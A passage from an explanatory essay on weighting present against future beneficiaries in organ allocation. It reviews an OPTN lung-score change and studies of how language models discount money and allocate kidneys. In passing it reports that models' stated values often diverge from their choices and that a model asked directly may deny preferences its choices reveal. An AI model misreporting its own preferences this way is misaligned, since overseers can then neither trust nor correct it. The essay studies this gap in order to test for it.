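In November 2025, the board then voted 30 to 2 to raise the share of the lung score given to distance from 10% to 15% and reduce the other shares in proportion. It hoped that simpler logistics would keep hospitals following the order of the waiting list. OPTN (2025) reported that, in rushed simulations, deaths on the waiting list rose when the share for distance went above 15%. Every member of the lung committee was uncomfortable with any change, because out-of-order transplants were already falling, but the committee recommended this version if the board insisted.

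The new score took effect in May 2026, and HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited public comments until July 3. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington objected that the network had made the change before consulting. The change will expire in May 2027 unless the board adopts or replaces it.

### Safeguards

This history is useful to anyone adding a time weight to an allocator, because the network got some safeguards right and learned from its mistakes that it needed others.

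An allocator's designers should test a range of weights before choosing one. For a time weight, a sensible range is from 0% to at least 16.8%, the rate from the pollution survey. The system can report the break-even rate beside each decision to wait, so that staff can see which decisions depend on the weight. Such tests used to be slow, but *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a kidney simulator that cut the time for one simulated year from over six hours to about 15 seconds, and reports results for 50,000 policies. On one machine, 50,000 one-year runs would now take about nine days instead of 34 years.

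The designers should also limit the risk the system can impose on present patients. Otherwise, a high weight on later people could justify holding back one donor after another while the same patient gets sicker. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, studies a similar conflict between regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs overall, but a policy that maximises the total can take so many organs from well-supplied regions that they would do better alone. Okada looks for the best policy that leaves each region at least about as well off as it would have been alone.

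Present patients could have the same kind of protection. Unlike regions, which share in the gains from merging, a patient who gives up a kidney for someone who arrives next month may get nothing in return. A rule that no present patient may lose anything would therefore forbid most waiting. A workable limit might let the system add at most two percentage points to anyone's risk of dying on the list. In the earlier example of the living donor, waiting exposed the present patient to a 10% risk of having no transplant. If half of the patients in that position would die, making the donor wait adds five points to the patient's risk of dying. The limit would forbid this even though waiting saves more people in expectation, and the designers would have to accept that openly.

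Publishing the weights lets outsiders check them, but percentages can mislead. The lung change sounds modest, from 10% to 15%. The board also replaced the formulas for distance, and together these changes had a much larger effect:

| Hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, compared with one at 400 | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 1.25 | 9 |
| Points for each expected year of life after transplant | 5.0 | 4.7 |
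| Extra expected survival needed to make up for the distance | 3 months | 23 months |

Anyone can use the published formulas to work out how an allocator weighs present against future beneficiaries, but few patients will. Its operators should also publish the trade-offs in terms a patient can judge, such as how many people helped in two, ten and thirty years the system treats as equal to one person helped today. They should list any cut-off dates next to those figures.

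Every weight also needs a review date. The lung change has an expiry date, and the network plans monthly figures and detailed quarterly reports, broken down by age, blood type, height and other characteristics. Those reports depend on data that people can see. In June 2026, a month after the change took effect, a board member asked for an update on dashboards that would show out-of-order transplants for each organ, and staff were still building them.

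Reviewers of a time weight should record every case in which the system held back a donor or a budget for a future beneficiary. They can then compare how often the expected patients arrived with how often the system predicted they would, and check what happened to the people who waited. If the forecasts were too optimistic, the designers should correct P(t), not D(t). They should change D(t), the moral weight, only after surveying people again or making a new argument for it.

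## How language models weigh sooner against later when they choose

An aid fund might hand part of its work to an agent, a language model that can read records, run other software and make decisions over many steps. If it is told only to help as many people as possible, the agent still has to choose between saving 8 lives today and trying to save 12 in thirty years. Its choice implies a weight on later people that the trustees never set. A matching program with an explicit time weight avoids this problem, but a language model may apply a preference it learned in training wherever its instructions don't settle the choice.

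### Money now or more money later

Researchers have mostly used imaginary money to measure how models weigh sooner against later. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, and calculated a discount factor from it.

A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the discount factors for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was also better for more capable models. But a hyperbolic curve can give the future little weight, since with a k of 5 a year, money in five years gets a weight of only 0.04. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't establish the conclusion in *Utility Engineering* that these models place considerable weight on the future. The paper's main analysis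 left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists give to people. One item offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. The delays are in days, so the discount rate, k, is a daily rate.

| Respondent | k per day | Amount in one year as good as $100 today, at that k |
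|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $158 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $191 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $575 |

The models look five to eight times as patient as people, but only because people are so impatient about small sums. If an agent applied a k of 0.0016 a day to lives, one life now would count as much as about 4 lives in five years or 16 in twenty-five. The median answers from Americans in the pollution survey were 2.3 and 6. Extrapolating from delays of days and months to decades is risky, but designers shouldn't be much reassured by the models' apparent patience.

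The low discount rates also disappear under a finer test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept each immediate amount fixed and varied the later one, up to 20 times the immediate amount, to find where the model switched to the later one. Qwen3-4B's median k rose to 0.018, seven times its questionnaire value and higher than the human figure. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 items. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When playing a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days. At $925 it gave nearly the same argument for taking the money immediately, but chose the later amount.

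Other tests found odd patterns. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models at the patient end of the range. Several, including GPT-4.1, had a discount factor above 1, meaning they preferred a sum later to the same sum now. That makes little sense, because money received now can be kept for later. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't follow the basic pattern in which a larger premium or a shorter delay makes waiting more attractive. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used trade-offs specific to AI systems and found coherent preferences in only 4 of 48 combinations of model and type of trade-off. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models also differ in how they trade waiting time against money.

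### Deadlines and the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts included a time horizon. When it was one, two or five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always or nearly always chose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended almost entirely on which option came first.

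Without a time horizon, the order mattered for some of the stronger models too:

| Model | Chose the ten-year option when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Sonnet mostly picked whichever option was listed second, so its average of 55% is not good evidence of mild patience. Opus and GPT-5.4 do seem to prefer the larger, later sum.

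Even a steady preference of this kind is weak evidence about the discount rate. Anyone who discounts at less than ln(5)/9.5, or 17% a year, should prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. The test therefore can't distinguish a rate of 0% from one of 16%, so it can't settle the clinic's choice between a transplant now and new equipment, where the break-even rate was 13%. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 only 62.5% of the time but always chose $300,000, so its rate for money may not be far below 17%.

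### Changing the preference with a prompt or from inside

Telling a model to care about the future sometimes makes it more willing to wait. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) instructed 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". The models then read eight choices between sums of around 20 cents at different dates, and gave the number of the first one where they would wait for the later sum.

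The largest change this test could detect was 0.33, from a discount factor of 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to it. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered.

Newer models may well follow such instructions better. But "future-oriented" doesn't specify whether a life in thirty years should count for 0.9 of a life today or 0.4, so a designer should state the number.

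Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to change the time preference of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from inside the model. They first ran it on pairs of prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This and other methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, where time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters. Just before the model began its reply, this detail was reduced to a signal for either the short-term or the long-term option.

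The researchers then added a fixed pattern of activity to one layer at a time. At best, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model, and nobody can yet use the method to set a discount rate of 0.5%.

### From the chooser's money to other people's lives

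The money in these tests goes to the chooser. A language model has no living expenses, so its answers probably imitate what people write about money. The Tehran survey showed that even among people, a private discount rate is a poor guide to a social one.

Some tests come closer to an allocator's problem. *Story Imprinting* (2026) includes a rubric that classifies models' opinions as longtermist or neartermist. Its neartermist category covers both the moral view that present people deserve much more weight and the belief that long-term predictions are too unreliable to act on. A model could therefore be classed as neartermist while valuing all lives equally, just as many Americans chose the present programme because they expected a cure. *Right vs. Right* (2024) includes conflicts between the short and the long term among its 1,730 moral dilemmas, but counting how often a model chooses the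 long term would not give a trade-off ratio.

*Utility Engineering* calculated trade-off ratios for lives in different countries, but not for lives at different dates. GPT-4o's choices implied that about 10 lives in the United States were worth 1 in Japan, although asking the model directly about such preferences may produce a denial. These ratios also depend on wording, as GPT-4o's preferences between nations and religions become much weaker when each option states who will die.

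The same method could measure how much weight a model gives to later lives. The researchers described each outcome as N units of some good and fitted its value with a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b. A designer could use "people saved today" and "people saved in 25 years" as the two goods, then calculate how many people saved in 25 years the model treats as equal to 100 saved today.

An agent can also neglect later beneficiaries because it fails to foresee how its actions will affect them. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of agents shared a resource, such as a fishery, that would run out if they took too much. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The study suggests that the agents couldn't work out the long-term effects of taking too much, a forecasting failure like that of a myopic matching program. Asking them to consider what would happen if everyone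 acted the same way made the resource last about four months longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that the newer DeepSeek-V3 managed the resource about as well as GPT-4-turbo, one of the stronger earlier models.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

Tests in which a model chooses between two patients show how models allocate a scarce good to other people, though both patients need it now. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices that people had faced in three earlier studies.

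The models mostly made the same choices as people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but they often ranked the attributes differently. In Freedman and colleagues' 28 comparisons, people gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the other attributes. People made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had also had cancer.

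The gap was larger on the controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where most models often favoured the patient whom most people rejected. Models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained, and less to the time already spent waiting. An agent with these priorities might hold a kidney for a later patient with a better prognosis more readily than the public would like.

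The models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. Across 14 scenarios, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, compared with 0.2–6% for the eight models listed. Some of that gap is expected, because the human figure includes disagreement between people as well as individuals changing their minds. But when the researchers offered a coin flip, people used it regularly and models hardly ever did. Options such as "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

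Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each person. The best one, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of choices correctly before this training and 77% after it. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, so a designer who only wants to copy these choices doesn't need a language model.

When the data included coin flips, the trained models learned to flip coins but not when to do it. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and the models did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where people had flipped.

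### Judging responsibility without acting on it

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models could give a kidney to either of two patients or let chance decide. One patient's heavy drinking, drug use or smoking may have contributed to their kidney disease, while the other had no such history.

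| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

In a related set of cases, the models judged responsibility for the habit almost exactly as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42. But when they had to allocate the kidney, most chose at random. They also rated deciding on the basis of the habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

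The models' answers were consistent. They held one patient responsible, considered it unfair to use that against the patient, and chose accordingly. The records of their reasoning usually show the same steps. Results were similar when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so the fairness ratings weren't just excuses for a choice the model had already made. Many ethicists would defend the models' position, so the gap between whom the models held responsible and how they chose is not by itself a reason to retrain them.

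These models often chose chance, while those in *Who Gets the Kidney?* almost never did. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the cases. The two patients in their study differed only in something the models didn't use to choose between them, while the patients in the earlier paper differed in several ways that the models did use. The wording of the option doesn't explain the difference, because models still chose chance when the option was "flip a coin".

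An agent that considered dates irrelevant might choose at random between saving a patient today and saving an identical patient next year. Those choices would fit a discount factor of 1, but they wouldn't show what the agent would do if waiting could save 1.3 patients instead of 1.

### Instructing, training and testing an agent

A designer who asked these models only about responsibility would have mispredicted most of their allocations. Asking about fairness would have worked much better, but it is hard to know in advance which consideration a model's choice will depend on. An agent's statement that future people matter equally is weak evidence that it will hold a kidney for one of them.

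*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. How well the two matched depended heavily on which answers were allowed. When models could stay neutral in the concrete situations, many consistently did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Giving a model its own ranking of 16 values to follow didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, so a paragraph of principles in the instructions is a poor safeguard.

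Applying the time weight in ordinary code is safer than leaving it to the model. The model can read medical records and help with the forecasts, and the code can then multiply the forecasts by the discount factor. If the model has to make the choice itself, its instructions should state the discount factor for each date and that the forecasts already include the risks.

The designer should then test the agent's choices directly. Suppose the instructions set a rate of 0.5% a year, and the agent can save 100 people now or 120 in two years, both with certainty. It should save the 120. At 16.8% a year, the rate from the pollution survey, waiting would be worthwhile only if it saved about 140 people, so choosing the 100 would suggest that the agent is using a much higher rate than it was given. The test should cover a range of numbers and delays, and vary the order and wording as a survey of people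 would.

An agent's hypothetical answers may still differ from its decisions at work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The equivalent for an allocator is to let the agent run a simulated waiting list for several years and calculate from its decisions how much weight it gives future beneficiaries relative to present ones.

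Training can change a model's choices. *Utility Engineering* trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73% to 91%. A language model simulated the citizens, so the result shows that training can move preferences towards a target, but not that real citizens want that target. Training an agent to weigh this year's patients against next year's would require data on choices between people at different dates, which the existing kidney studies lack. Operators should repeat the tests whenever they replace the underlying model, since the new one may respond differently to the same instructions.
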